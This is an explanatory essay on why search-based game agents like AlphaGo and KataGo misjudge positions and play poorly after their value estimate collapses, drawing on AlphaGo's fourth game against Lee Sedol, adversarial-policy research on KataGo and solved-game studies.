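# How search-based agents behave after a sudden collapse in their own value estimate

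## How a search agent estimates its chances and chooses a move

A search-based game agent is a program that picks its moves by looking ahead through possible continuations and scoring the positions at the end of them. The strongest programs for Go and chess work this way. As it plays, the agent keeps updating its value estimate, a number for how well it expects to do from the current position, usually its probability of winning. Occasionally an unexpected move shows that this estimate was badly wrong. The estimate drops within a few moves, and the agent sometimes then plays well below its usual strength. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lost a game to the champion Lee Sedol in this way in March 2016. The proposed explanations are a gap in what the program had learned about positions, a search that picks poor moves once the game is going wrong, or an objective that rewards taking risks when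 behind. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the agent computes its value estimate and uses it to choose a move.

### The game

Most of the evidence comes from Go. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones removes that group from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (2013), programs usually score the final board by giving each player a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also gets komi, typically 7.5 points, to offset the advantage of moving first. The player with the higher score wins, and the margin doesn't matter.

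In some positions the two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the ko rule forbids a recapture that would repeat the position. A player who wants the stone back must first play somewhere else, ideally a ko threat, which is a move the opponent must answer or lose something large. Once the opponent has answered, the board has changed and the recapture is legal. Each player has a limited number of ko threats, and playing one when there is no ko to fight usually wastes it.

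### One visit through the tree

Modern agents first evaluate a position with a neural network that has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a prior probability, an initial estimate of how much attention the search should give it. The value head predicts the result, commonly on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), so 0.10 means a 55% chance of winning. Both learn from games that the program plays against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how they trained AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo. Training adjusts the value head to better predict the actual winner of each game, and the policy head to favour the moves that the search ended up favouring. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the policy network of the open-source Go program KataGo is competitive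 with top professionals even without search.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then refines these impressions. It builds a tree one visit at a time, with the current position at the root and legal moves as branches. The *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from the developers of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), describes four steps in each visit. The search starts at the root and follows one move after another, by a rule given below, until it reaches a position at the edge of the tree (selection). It adds that position to the tree, and the policy head supplies priors for the moves leading out of it (expansion). The value head scores the position, unless the game is over there, in which case the rules supply the exact result (evaluation). The search then goes back up the path to the root, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new score in its average (backing up).

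That last step takes an average, whereas older chess programs used the value of the line in which both sides play their best moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that a neural network's scattered errors tend to cancel out when averaged over a large subtree, while a best-line search carries the largest error straight to the root. The drawback is that an average falls slowly when one line turns out to refute all the rest.

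The evaluation step has changed since 2016, when *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the original AlphaGo. That program scored a position by averaging the output of a separate value network and the result of a playout, a quick game from that position to the end. A crude, fast policy chose the moves for both sides in the playout. This policy matched expert moves only 24.2% of the time, against 57.0% for the full policy network, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo was much stronger with both the value network and playouts, with an Elo rating of 2,890, against 2,416 with playouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. A 230-point lead on the Elo scale means a 79% chance of winning.

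The first value network was trained on complete human games and largely memorised their outcomes. Its squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The version that played Lee Sedol kept the same general design, but its networks were larger and its value network was trained on AlphaGo's own fast games.

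AlphaGo Zero dropped playouts and merged the policy and value networks into one. Silver and Hassabis (2017) say in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program relies on the quality of its network instead. It beat the Lee Sedol version 100 games to 0. Lc0 and KataGo also use a single network and no playouts. In all three programs, the value estimate is an average of value-head outputs and the exact results of any finished games the search tree reaches. If the value head misjudges some kind of position, the program has no separate scoring method to check it against.

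### The selection rule, and a good move with one visit

At each position on the way down, the search follows the move with the highest total under a rule known as PUCT:

Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average score of the visits that have gone through the move, from the point of view of the player making it. P is the move's prior from the policy head. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those that went through this move, and C is a constant that sets how widely the search spreads. Q favours moves that have done well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has visited little, and it shrinks as n grows. The value of C varies between programs. AlphaGo used 5, KataGo's original paper gives 1.1, and the default in Lc0's *Engine parameters* is 1.75, rising as visits accumulate.

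An invented example shows what the rule does to a move that the policy head dislikes. Take three candidates, X, Y and Z, and set C to 1. Visits to X average 0.10 and visits to Y average 0.05. Z is much the best move, and a deep search would put it at 0.80, a 90% chance of winning. But the policy head gives Z a prior of only 1%, and the value head, on its first look at the position after Z, returns −0.10. After 1,600 visits, the number AlphaGo Zero used per move in training, the search stands like this:

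| Move | Prior P | Average Q | Visits n | PUCT total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1,433 | 0.120 |
| Y | 0.29 | 0.05 | 166 | 0.119 |
| Z | 0.01 | −0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |

Z got its single visit after the other two moves had received roughly 240, and it won't get another until about 1,900. If all three moves had scored the same, visits would have split roughly in proportion to the priors, and Z would have had about 16.

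The search neglected Z only because the move was both rated unlikely and given a poor first evaluation. If the value head had returned 0.80 on the first visit, Z would have received the next visit and most of those after it. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, reports seeing searches in informal tests that never returned to a good but unlikely move after a poor first evaluation. During training, KataGo counters this by forcing a minimum number of visits on any move that has had at least one. For Z that minimum would be about six. Wu turns off such exploratory settings when the aim is to play as strongly as possible.

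The score given to an unvisited move also affects when the search first tries it. AlphaGo Zero starts the move at 0, which represents an even game. KataGo and Lc0 start it at the average score of the position above, minus a penalty, on the assumption that untried moves are probably worse than those already tried. With KataGo's penalty, Z would get its first visit only after about 580 visits had gone to other moves.

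More search helps, but less than one might hope. Under the formula, the number of visits needed before the search tries Z a second time grows with the inverse square of Z's prior. At a prior of one in ten thousand, that takes 16 million visits. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, or just under five million in a one-minute move.

### From the tree to the board

When time runs out, the agent usually plays the move with the most visits, here X. A move can have a high average after only three lucky evaluations, and Silver and colleagues preferred visit counts to averages for AlphaGo because counts are less sensitive to such outliers. If the most visited move and the highest-scoring move differed, AlphaGo searched for longer. KataGo, which *Analysing KataGo* (2024) ranks as the strongest open-source Go program of the AlphaZero line, has a setting that instead uses a lower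 confidence bound, which is a move's average minus a margin that is wider when the move has fewer visits. A user in the forum thread *KataGo Parameters* (2023) recalled that the setting had raised the program's rating in internal tests, though this is weak evidence that it works, even if it fits the reasoning.

On the next turn, the agent reuses part of its earlier search. The position now on the board becomes the new root, and the program keeps the branches beneath it, with their counts and averages, and discards the rest. The agent may keep a large part of its earlier search after an expected reply from the opponent, but it keeps almost nothing after a reply it had hardly visited.

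Suppose X, Y and Z are the opponent's replies to a move the agent is considering. The selection rule works the same way for these replies, but from the opponent's side. Z's one visit in 1,600 barely changes the average, so the agent estimates its chances after the move at about 45%, when they are really 10%. It may well play the move. If the opponent replies with Z, the resulting position becomes the root, every new visit goes beneath it, and the estimate falls toward 10%.

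### What counts as a collapse

A collapse is a large fall in the value estimate, within one or a few moves, that happens because the earlier estimate was wrong. Go and chess involve no chance or hidden information, so every position has a fixed result under perfect play, and an opponent's move can't make that result worse for the agent. A sharp drop after the opponent moves therefore means that the earlier estimate was too high for the result under perfect play.

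An agent's value estimate can collapse even if its estimates are good in general. The value head learns to predict the results of games between imperfect players. If it is well calibrated, the agent wins 70% of the games it rates at 70% and loses the other 30%, and in each of those losses the estimate has to fall at some point. A single collapse is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration, while repeated collapses in the same kind of position are much stronger evidence.

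Accounts of a collapse often confuse three things that can happen many moves apart: the error, its recognition, and later play. Suppose an agent estimates its chances at 70% up to move 80 and at 25% by move 84. The error is the mistaken estimate, which may date back to move 60, when the agent entered a position it misjudged. Recognition is the fall in the estimate between moves 80 and 84, when the search finally gives the critical line enough visits. Later play is the quality of the agent's moves from then on. An agent that recognises its error late will often lose even if it plays perfectly afterwards, because the position is already bad. The loss therefore doesn't show how well it played after the collapse. Judging later play requires comparing the agent's moves with the best ones still available, or with those the same program would play if it started fresh from the same position.

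With a standard tree-search agent, that last comparison should show little difference, because so little carries over from one move to the next. The network's weights stay fixed during a game. Apart from the board and the clock, the agent keeps only the reused tree and whatever move history the network takes as input. The tree's averages may still contain scores from before recognition, but new visits dilute them, and after a truly unexpected move the reused tree contains few old scores. The 2016 AlphaGo's network received the number of turns since each stone was played. AlphaGo Zero's receives the last eight board positions because, as Silver and colleagues point out, the ban on repetition means the stones alone don't fully describe the state of the game. AlphaZero also uses eight steps of history. A network could in principle learn to treat a position differently depending on how the last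 few moves went, but none of these inputs includes the agent's earlier value estimates or the fact that its estimate has just fallen.

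## AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol, move by move

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played their fourth game in Seoul on 13 March 2016. It has become the standard example of a collapse in an agent's value estimate because the error, its recognition and the weak play afterwards came at different moves, and because Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, posted figures for the estimate the same day. Lee, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, had already lost the first three games of five. AlphaGo had Black, so it played the odd-numbered moves. Each player had two hours, then three one-minute overtime periods. A player could overrun the minute twice in overtime, but lost the game on the third overrun.

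Go players name each intersection by a letter for its column (skipping I) and a number for its row, so K10 and L10 are next to each other.

### The wedge at move 78

Lee began by taking territory along the edges and in the corners, which let AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence across the top and centre, and then he invaded it. He had been trying this plan since game 2, according to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016). By move 76 the plan seemed to be failing again, and commentators had begun to think Lee's position was lost.

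At move 78 Lee played a wedge, placing a stone on L11 between black stones at K11 and M11. AlphaGo, playing Black, could have left the stone one move from capture by taking either of the two empty points beside it, L10 or L12. It played K10 instead.

Most spectators took the wedge for a winning move. Gu Li, a top Chinese professional commentating on the game, called it divine and said he hadn't seen it coming. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) quotes Redmond that day calling it "really brilliant" and crediting it with enabling Lee to win. By the next day, after a careful review, Redmond was convinced that it didn't work. He had gone over the key points with DeepMind's team on the evening of the game and again at breakfast, and Garlock reports that the team was still trying to understand the program's mistake.

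Others reached the same view. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a forum thread started by apetresc on the day of the game, a strong amateur reported that two more professionals, Kim Myungwan and Hajin Lee, couldn't find a way to make the wedge work against correct play. Solomon, another strong amateur, argued that the correct reply was L10. That move was hard to find. A third poster noted that An Younggil, a professional who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, hadn't seen it while he was watching. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) analysed the game with KataGo, which still had Black comfortably ahead after the wedge.

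The wedge may still have been Lee's best move. David Ormerod called it the only move that would keep Lee in contention, in a Go Game Guru article quoted in Lyons's blog post on analysing performance in sport. The wedge was hard to answer correctly, which is what a player needs when losing against correct play.

Redmond's finding changes the account of where AlphaGo went wrong. If Black had a good answer to the wedge, a high estimate was still justified when Lee played it. AlphaGo gave away its advantage one move later, with K10, and its estimate was wrong from then on.

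### Seventy per cent at move 79

Hassabis described the collapse in three Twitter posts. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* quotes the first two. In the first, he wrote that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87". In the second, he said the mistake was at move 79 but the program realised it only around move 87. In the third, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87".

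These are the main public figures for the collapse, and they are rough. They cover only the value network's output, but AlphaGo chose its moves with a search that combined that output with playout results, so the estimate it acted on may have been different. Hassabis also didn't say how low the estimate fell. DeepMind had set the program to resign when its estimated chance of winning dropped below 20%, and it played on for another 93 moves, so the estimate probably stayed above that level for most of the game.

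After move 79, Lee extended from the wedge with M10, AlphaGo took L12, and Lee replied at K12, which Go Game Guru considered another strong move. AlphaGo then switched to the right of the centre with moves 83 and 85, which Go Game Guru found appropriate. Lee's move 86 left four black stones on that side with a single empty point beside them. AlphaGo's estimate dived on its next turn, move 87.

One popular explanation for the late recognition is that AlphaGo assigned the wedge too low a probability for it to be worth searching. In a blog post after the match, which Lyons also quotes, Hassabis wrote that the wedge had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played". A poster in the forum thread remembered an interview in which Hassabis gave even lower odds. These odds measure how likely the move was, not how good it was. With a prior that low, the search would have spent very little time on the wedge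 before Lee played it.

But the low odds can't be the whole explanation. The same blog post gives equally long odds against a human choosing the move that AlphaGo made at move 37 of game 2, yet AlphaGo found it and played it. The wedge's low prior could have led AlphaGo to play move 77, which allowed the wedge. But Hassabis identified AlphaGo's reply to the wedge as the mistake, and by then the wedge was on the board and its prior no longer mattered.

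AlphaGo may have answered the wedge too quickly. The poster who remembered the interview suggested that it had spent a normal amount of time on the move but without the earlier search it could usually build on, and so had analysed it less deeply than an expected move. A second poster, yoyoma, cited a chart of thinking times that showed AlphaGo taking its usual minute or so over move 79 and longer over move 87. Yoyoma doubted that more time at move 79 would have helped, since the estimate stayed high until move 87. That seems right for a modest amount of extra time, because AlphaGo searched again at moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position closer to the trouble, and the estimate apparently stayed high.

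Ormerod noted that no analysis from DeepMind was available yet, but he believed that a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search explained moves 79 to 87. To save effort, the search neglects lines that look irrelevant, and occasionally one of them matters. The refutation is then, in his phrase, "off the search radar". This would explain why the program did not detect that its position was bad. For the reasons above, the neglected line would have to come after K10, deeper in the tree than the wedge itself.

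### Moves 87 to 101

People remember AlphaGo's next eight moves as a breakdown. Irpan (2016), who posted notes on each game during the match, called them "surprisingly awful". He had played about ten games of Go but could still tell that one of these moves, apparently move 93, was terrible. Lee said after the game that AlphaGo had difficulty responding to certain unexpected moves, and that this led to more mistakes.

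The game record shows that several of these moves gave something up for nothing. A journalist at the press conference said that experts watching game 4 had found the moves senseless but had hesitated to call them mistakes. They had some reason to be careful, because earlier in the match AlphaGo had played moves that looked like mistakes but gave up points to make a winning position safer. That explanation doesn't apply to game 4, where AlphaGo was no longer protecting a lead.

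The clearest example is the group of four black stones on the right. AlphaGo added stones to it at moves 87, 89, 93 and 101, bringing it to eight. It never connected the group to safety or enclosed the two separate spaces the group needed to survive, and Lee eventually captured it. AlphaGo used move 91 to capture the wedge stone. Lee broke into the centre at J11 with his next move, and by then, according to Go Game Guru, he had taken the lead.

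Move 97 was a different kind of waste. AlphaGo played C4 in the lower left, between two white stones, threatening to separate them. Lee answered on the adjacent point, which removed the threat and left the new stone one move from capture. AlphaGo never tried to save it, and Lee captured it at move 138.

A threat like this is worth keeping even if it leads nowhere by itself, because it can serve later as a ko threat and may become more powerful if the stones around it change. A player who makes the threat when the answer is obvious loses those options and gains nothing. This is equally bad play whether the player wants to win by as many points as possible or just to win. It also makes little sense as a desperate gamble, because a gamble needs a realistic chance that the opponent will make a mistake.

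Lee's shortage of time made simple threats even less useful. By Irpan's account, he had been in overtime since move 90 and had to play every move within a minute. A post to a mathematics mailing list, *Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast*, put his lead at perhaps two to five points and noted that he had used up two of his three overtime periods, while AlphaGo had used only about an hour of its two. According to the post, a top human in AlphaGo's place would have complicated the game and set Lee one or two problems too hard to solve in a minute. When a threat had an obvious answer, Lee could see his reply at once and use the remaining time to think about the rest of the board.

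Ormerod described moves 87 to 101 as typical of the mistakes that Monte Carlo programs make. Later retellings often merge this with his remark about moves 79 to 87, since he blamed the search in both, but the two remarks describe different failures. In the earlier moves, the program overlooks a line, so its estimate doesn't show that it is losing. In the later ones, its estimate has already fallen and it still picks bad moves. A program could easily have one fault without the other, for example if it overlooked a danger but defended well afterward.

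### Move 105 to the resignation

An Younggil identified move 105, a black stone at L7, as the final losing move. This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's statement, in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016), that Lee had "pressured" AlphaGo into a mistake it couldn't recover from. If the game was beyond saving after move 79, the ugly moves from 87 to 101 didn't affect the result. But if An was right, AlphaGo still had a chance as late as move 104, and its play after its value estimate collapsed contributed to the loss.

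The evidence doesn't settle this. An, a human professional, made his judgment soon after the game and had missed L10 while watching. Hassabis posted that day, before his team had worked out what had happened. "Losing move" is also ambiguous. It can mean the move that turned a won position into a lost one under perfect play, or the last point at which the player still had practical chances. An may well have meant the second, since Go Game Guru already had Lee ahead by move 92.

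AlphaGo's play later improved. Go Game Guru praised its tactics from move 131 to move 141, and Irpan wrote that it reduced Lee's lead in the endgame. Lee made no serious mistakes in reply. The worst moves came in a burst that began when the estimate fell. Any explanation of them also has to account for AlphaGo playing well again within about 30 moves of the end of that burst, although it was still behind.

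Some of AlphaGo's most obviously wasted ko threats came just before the end. At move 175 it played P14, which threatened to capture five white stones. Lee answered by capturing the eight-stone group on the right, which also rescued his five stones. AlphaGo renewed the threat at move 177 by playing O11, one of the points the capture had emptied, and Lee took that stone immediately. These two moves probably did AlphaGo no harm, since the game was almost over, but they are a poor guide to the earlier moves that damaged its position. AlphaGo resigned after Lee's move 180.

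### DeepMind's explanation

The closest thing to an official diagnosis came three months later, in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016 by Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul. A forum thread started by wineandgolover (2016), *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, includes notes on a recording of the talk and the text of his slide about game 4. Huang suggested two causes on the slide, each with a question mark. The first was a horizon effect, in which a search misses an outcome that lies further ahead than it looks ("The answer is too deep in the tree"). The second was a weakness in the value network, because its training set had contained too few similar positions. He also wrote that the latest version no longer had the problem.

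The two causes are compatible, because a search only has to look far ahead if the value network misjudges earlier positions. AlphaGo might have detected the danger after K10 with a better network, without searching the line to its end, or with a deeper search that reached positions even a weak network could judge correctly. Huang's question marks suggest that DeepMind either hadn't separated the two causes or didn't think it needed to once the program played the position correctly.

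Both suggestions concern move 79. They could explain why AlphaGo chose K10 and why its estimate stayed high for so long, but not why it then added stones to a doomed group or wasted the threat at C4. Someone in the audience asked how many similar weaknesses AlphaGo's network had, but the notes don't record an answer.

### What the public record leaves out

DeepMind published long commentaries on all five games in September 2016. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015, prepared them with two Chinese professionals. Garlock (2016) reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* that the commentaries included the program's "realtime assessments" of its games.

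*Game 5* (Fan, 2016) gives AlphaGo's win rate at only six points in a game of 280 moves, rising from 56% after move 26 to 92% at move 144. Readings that far apart could easily miss a fall that happens within a few moves. For game 4, Hassabis's posts give one approximate value estimate and the move at which it dropped.

Fan's commentary on game 5 shows why win-rate data is needed. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that let Lee kill a group of its stones. To someone watching the board, this could have looked like the start of another collapse, and Fan wondered whether the program had blundered again. He looked at the data and found that the win rate had barely changed and that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". AlphaGo went on to win.

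The search logs for each move from 77 to 105 would help most, but DeepMind hasn't published them. They would show which moves AlphaGo considered, how many visits each one received, and what scores the value network and the playouts gave them. The log for move 79 could show whether the search had tried L10 and misjudged it or had barely explored it. The log for move 93 could show whether AlphaGo found a better move but didn't play it, or rated every move about equally bad.

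DeepMind hasn't released the program, so outsiders can't set up the position at move 87 and check whether the same version, starting fresh, would play the same bad moves. Irpan predicted at the time that even DeepMind would manage "reasonable theories at best", because the program's choices came from averaging an enormous number of calculations that nobody could interpret. Later programs such as KataGo can estimate how much each of AlphaGo's moves hurt its position, but they can't show why AlphaGo chose those moves, because their networks and search are different.

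## The view that the learned evaluation was wrong all along

On this view, the value head evaluated the position wrongly from the start, and the collapse corrects the estimate once the search reaches positions that the value head can evaluate accurately. Aja Huang's suggestion that AlphaGo had trained on too few positions like the one in game 4 is a version of this view.

DeepMind knew about such errors before the match. In the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, says that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a hole in its knowledge that lasted for tens of moves. He predicted a 4–1 win on that basis. After game 4, beSUCCESS quoted him as saying that because AlphaGo learns from self-play, "it's hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur".

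The team couldn't reliably spot a delusion from outside either. In game 5 they were convinced that AlphaGo was misevaluating the position again, and they realised only in the last few moves that its high estimate had been right.

### How self-play leaves gaps

Because the value head learns from self-play, it learns little about positions that self-play rarely reaches. More games don't necessarily help, because both sides use the same network and share its misjudgments. Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe. The training data will show the error only if one side attacks such a group and captures it. But the network rates that attack as a waste of moves, so the capture rarely happens.

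Silver argues in the same interview that self-play lets a system correct its own errors, because when it predicts a win and then loses, it learns from the loss. This works for mistakes that lead to losses in self-play, but a mistake that neither side exploits can persist for a long time.

The value head, the part of the network that predicts the winner, also gets less information from each game than the policy head does. David Wu, KataGo's creator, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that a game provides plenty of feedback about individual moves but only one final result. The value head therefore learns more slowly and from noisier data.

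Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, examined how much an agent misses when it learns this way. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a solver can identify the best moves. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses.

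In 60 self-play games of Connect Four, the standard agent chose a move that the solver rated best 78.5% of the time. It made at least one mistake in every game, and the first usually came within the opening two moves. Some of these mistakes may not have affected the result, since the solver's scores also favour quicker wins. But in the game that Kong and colleagues traced, the result under perfect play changed repeatedly between a win, a draw and a loss. In Chomp, the agent played the traced games on square boards perfectly but matched the solver on only 47.4% of moves on a 10×11 board, where it became reliable only near the end, when few squares remained.

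Kong and colleagues point out that such errors spread, because a wrong value distorts the search that produces the moves and games for the next round of training. The error in the agent's value predictions fell to a fairly low level but kept spiking throughout training. These results show that self-play can produce a strong agent with large gaps in its knowledge. They are less informative about overconfidence, because the main tests scored the agent's moves rather than its value estimates.

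### Why the network gives no warning

A network trained to predict results has to output a probability for every position, including kinds it has never seen. It has no separate way to signal that a position is unfamiliar. If the patterns it recognizes in the position usually accompany a win, the output will be close to 100%.

Training penalises overconfidence only in positions that occur in the training data. KataGo's value loss, as Wu defines it, is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. If the network gives the eventual loser a 99.5% chance of winning, the position adds about 5.3 to this loss before weighting, compared with 0.7 at 50%. But if such positions make up one in 10,000 of the training data, correcting them all from 99.5% to 50% would reduce the average loss by less than 0.0005. Small improvements on common positions can usually reduce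 it more.

An agent can be well calibrated overall but terribly calibrated in a particular kind of position. For example, an agent might give ten million positions a 99% chance of winning, then lose all 1,000 that contain a certain rare shape and win 99% of the others. Its overall win rate in these positions would be 98.99%, so a standard calibration check would show almost no error. But an opponent who can steer the game towards the rare shape could exploit the agent's misjudgment of it.

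A network could have an extra output that estimates its own uncertainty. Wu built a term into KataGo for predicting how much the search's value at the root would vary, but gave it negligible or zero weight in training. *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (2026) argues for an explicit measure of uncertainty, on the grounds that a shallow search can't correct the network's confident errors. It also describes how agents that learn their own model of the game, such as MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, can assign high values to imagined positions that no valid game could reach. An uncertainty output might help in both cases, but if it learns from the same games as the value head, it could be overconfident about the same positions.

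### The ring-shaped group

The best evidence for this view comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, in which Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The program loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played at a superhuman setting.

The attacker wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. A connected group in Go usually branches like a tree, but in these games KataGo's stones loop around and join up with themselves, enclosing some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which is usually enough to decide the game.

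In one game that the team analysed, KataGo's estimate was reasonably above 90% before move 10, because the attacker had opened badly. Around move 20, the attacker began building a small square of four stones that looked dead by normal standards. From move 74, it spent more than 100 moves encircling KataGo's ring-shaped group, partly with those stones. Until the attacker's move 189, KataGo could have saved the group and won by a huge margin, with moves that a human who had played for a few months might have found. It didn't, and after move 189 the group was lost. The game continued for another 109 moves.

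Wang and colleagues tracked both programs' predictions through such games. KataGo typically put its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, then abruptly predicted a loss, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring. On average, its predictions did not become about as accurate as in ordinary self-play until 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling near zero. In one randomly chosen game, the swings came between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. Each ko capture plausibly changed whether the search could find the moves that capture the ring.

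The attacker's estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. The attacker had trained on thousands of games in which KataGo sometimes lost a ring and sometimes saved it, so its network had learned that either outcome was possible in these positions.

This view predicts a late, sudden fall in the value estimate. Before the capture, KataGo's value head rates the ring as safe, so the estimate stays high until enough search visits reach positions after the capture. KataGo is so far behind in those positions that the value head correctly evaluates them as lost.

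The claim that the estimate was wrong all along needs some qualification. At move 188 of the game above, KataGo was still winning under perfect play, so by that standard a 99% estimate was correct. It was a bad forecast only because KataGo would not respond to the danger in time. In 25 games the team sampled from matches against KataGo at a low search setting, the capture came on average about six moves after KataGo's last chance to win. The estimate was wrong by any standard only during those few moves, although KataGo's assessment of the ring was wrong for much longer.

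The team showed this by editing two positions, changing the colour of one stone or swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones to break the ring. The edits changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and edited boards very differently without any search, which means the fault is in the network.

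### Ninety-nine per cent and one per cent

An earlier attack by the same team exposed an even larger calibration error. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, an area with enemy stones doesn't count as territory, even if those stones could never survive. The attacker left stray stones in KataGo's area, waited for KataGo to pass, then passed too and won.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, in which KataGo played without search. After KataGo's final move, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, but it won 1.2% of the games. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points one move before a loss by about 86. The attacker's value head predicted that the attacker would win 98.6% of the games, and the attacker won 98.8%. A network can therefore learn to judge these positions accurately if its training includes them.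 The team conjectures that KataGo failed because the games were so unlike its self-play games.

KataGo's architecture might also contribute to its trouble with rings. It uses a convolutional network, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points. If such a network counts the empty points next to a group by passing totals from stone to stone, it could go around a ring and count some points twice. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports a test of whether convolution was to blame, in which the researchers trained a Go program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that the program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits per move, but it was still vulnerable to the original ring attack. The error can therefore occur without convolution, though convolution may make it easier to learn.

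Wu puts more weight on the rarity of rings. Players often judge whether an enclosed point is a secure eye by how many of its four diagonal corners the opponent holds. This rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for rings, where two apparently false eyes can keep a group alive. People also get this wrong at first, but usually understand once someone explains it. A network that has seen very few rings keeps applying the ordinary pattern. Retraining on ring positions has since fixed most of KataGo's errors.

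### A winning move and a predicted loss

A network's policy and value heads can also contradict each other. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that AlphaZero's training penalises policy and value errors separately and includes nothing to make the two outputs agree. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, which are all solved games, so they could compare the value head's output with the true result under perfect play.

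Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check every legal position. The agent quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value head was much less reliable. On the value head's usual scale of −1 to +1, the largest possible squared error is 4, from predicting a certain loss in a won position or the reverse. About 4% of positions had a squared error above 3. Errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited in training. In one example, the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

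The team looked for similar errors in the larger games by forcing the agent to play the move its search rated lowest, which pushed games into neglected positions. Across 100,000 games of Connect Four, the team found 52,768 endgame positions with a squared error above 1. The average error among them was 2.36, but that figure is high partly because the team kept only positions with large errors, and it doesn't measure how common such errors are.

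The team's measure of disagreement between the heads is harder to interpret. It turns the values of the positions one move ahead into move probabilities:

π_v(a) = exp(v_a) / Σ_b exp(v_b)

Here v_a is the value after move a. The team measures how much these probabilities differ from the search's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. But values between −1 and +1 can't produce a strongly peaked distribution. If one Connect Four move wins and the other six lose, a perfect value head gives the winning move a probability of only 55%. Comparing this with a search that always picks the winning move gives a divergence of about 0.59, even though the value head and the search agree completely. AlphaZero's average on the difficult Connect Four positions was 0.975, but some of that may not be real disagreement, so the direct comparison with the true results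 is better evidence.

Grupen and colleagues conclude that search can hide these faults, since an agent can play perfectly with a value head that is badly wrong in places. This helps explain how a strong program can have a serious blind spot that nobody notices.

### Chess positions built to fool computers

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) found similar errors in chess. They tested AlphaZero on 53 positions related to a puzzle by the mathematician Roger Penrose, which people can solve but chess programs tend to misjudge. A version of AlphaZero with shortened training used a million simulations per position and solved about 4% of them. It solved 12% of a second set of difficult puzzles, which required several correct moves in a row.

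In the original Penrose position, White can draw by moving the king to a neighbouring white square, and every other move loses. AlphaZero's policy head gave all the legal moves about the same probability. Its raw value, meaning the value head's output before any search, predicted a win for White even after the losing moves. In a related position, White had only two legal moves. Both led to a draw, but the raw value predicted a win after each.

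Search improved the estimate in the second position by lowering it to a draw. In the original Penrose position, search lowered the estimate too far, to a loss, although White could still draw. The search of an agent in that situation has shown that the agent isn't winning but hasn't found a way to draw.

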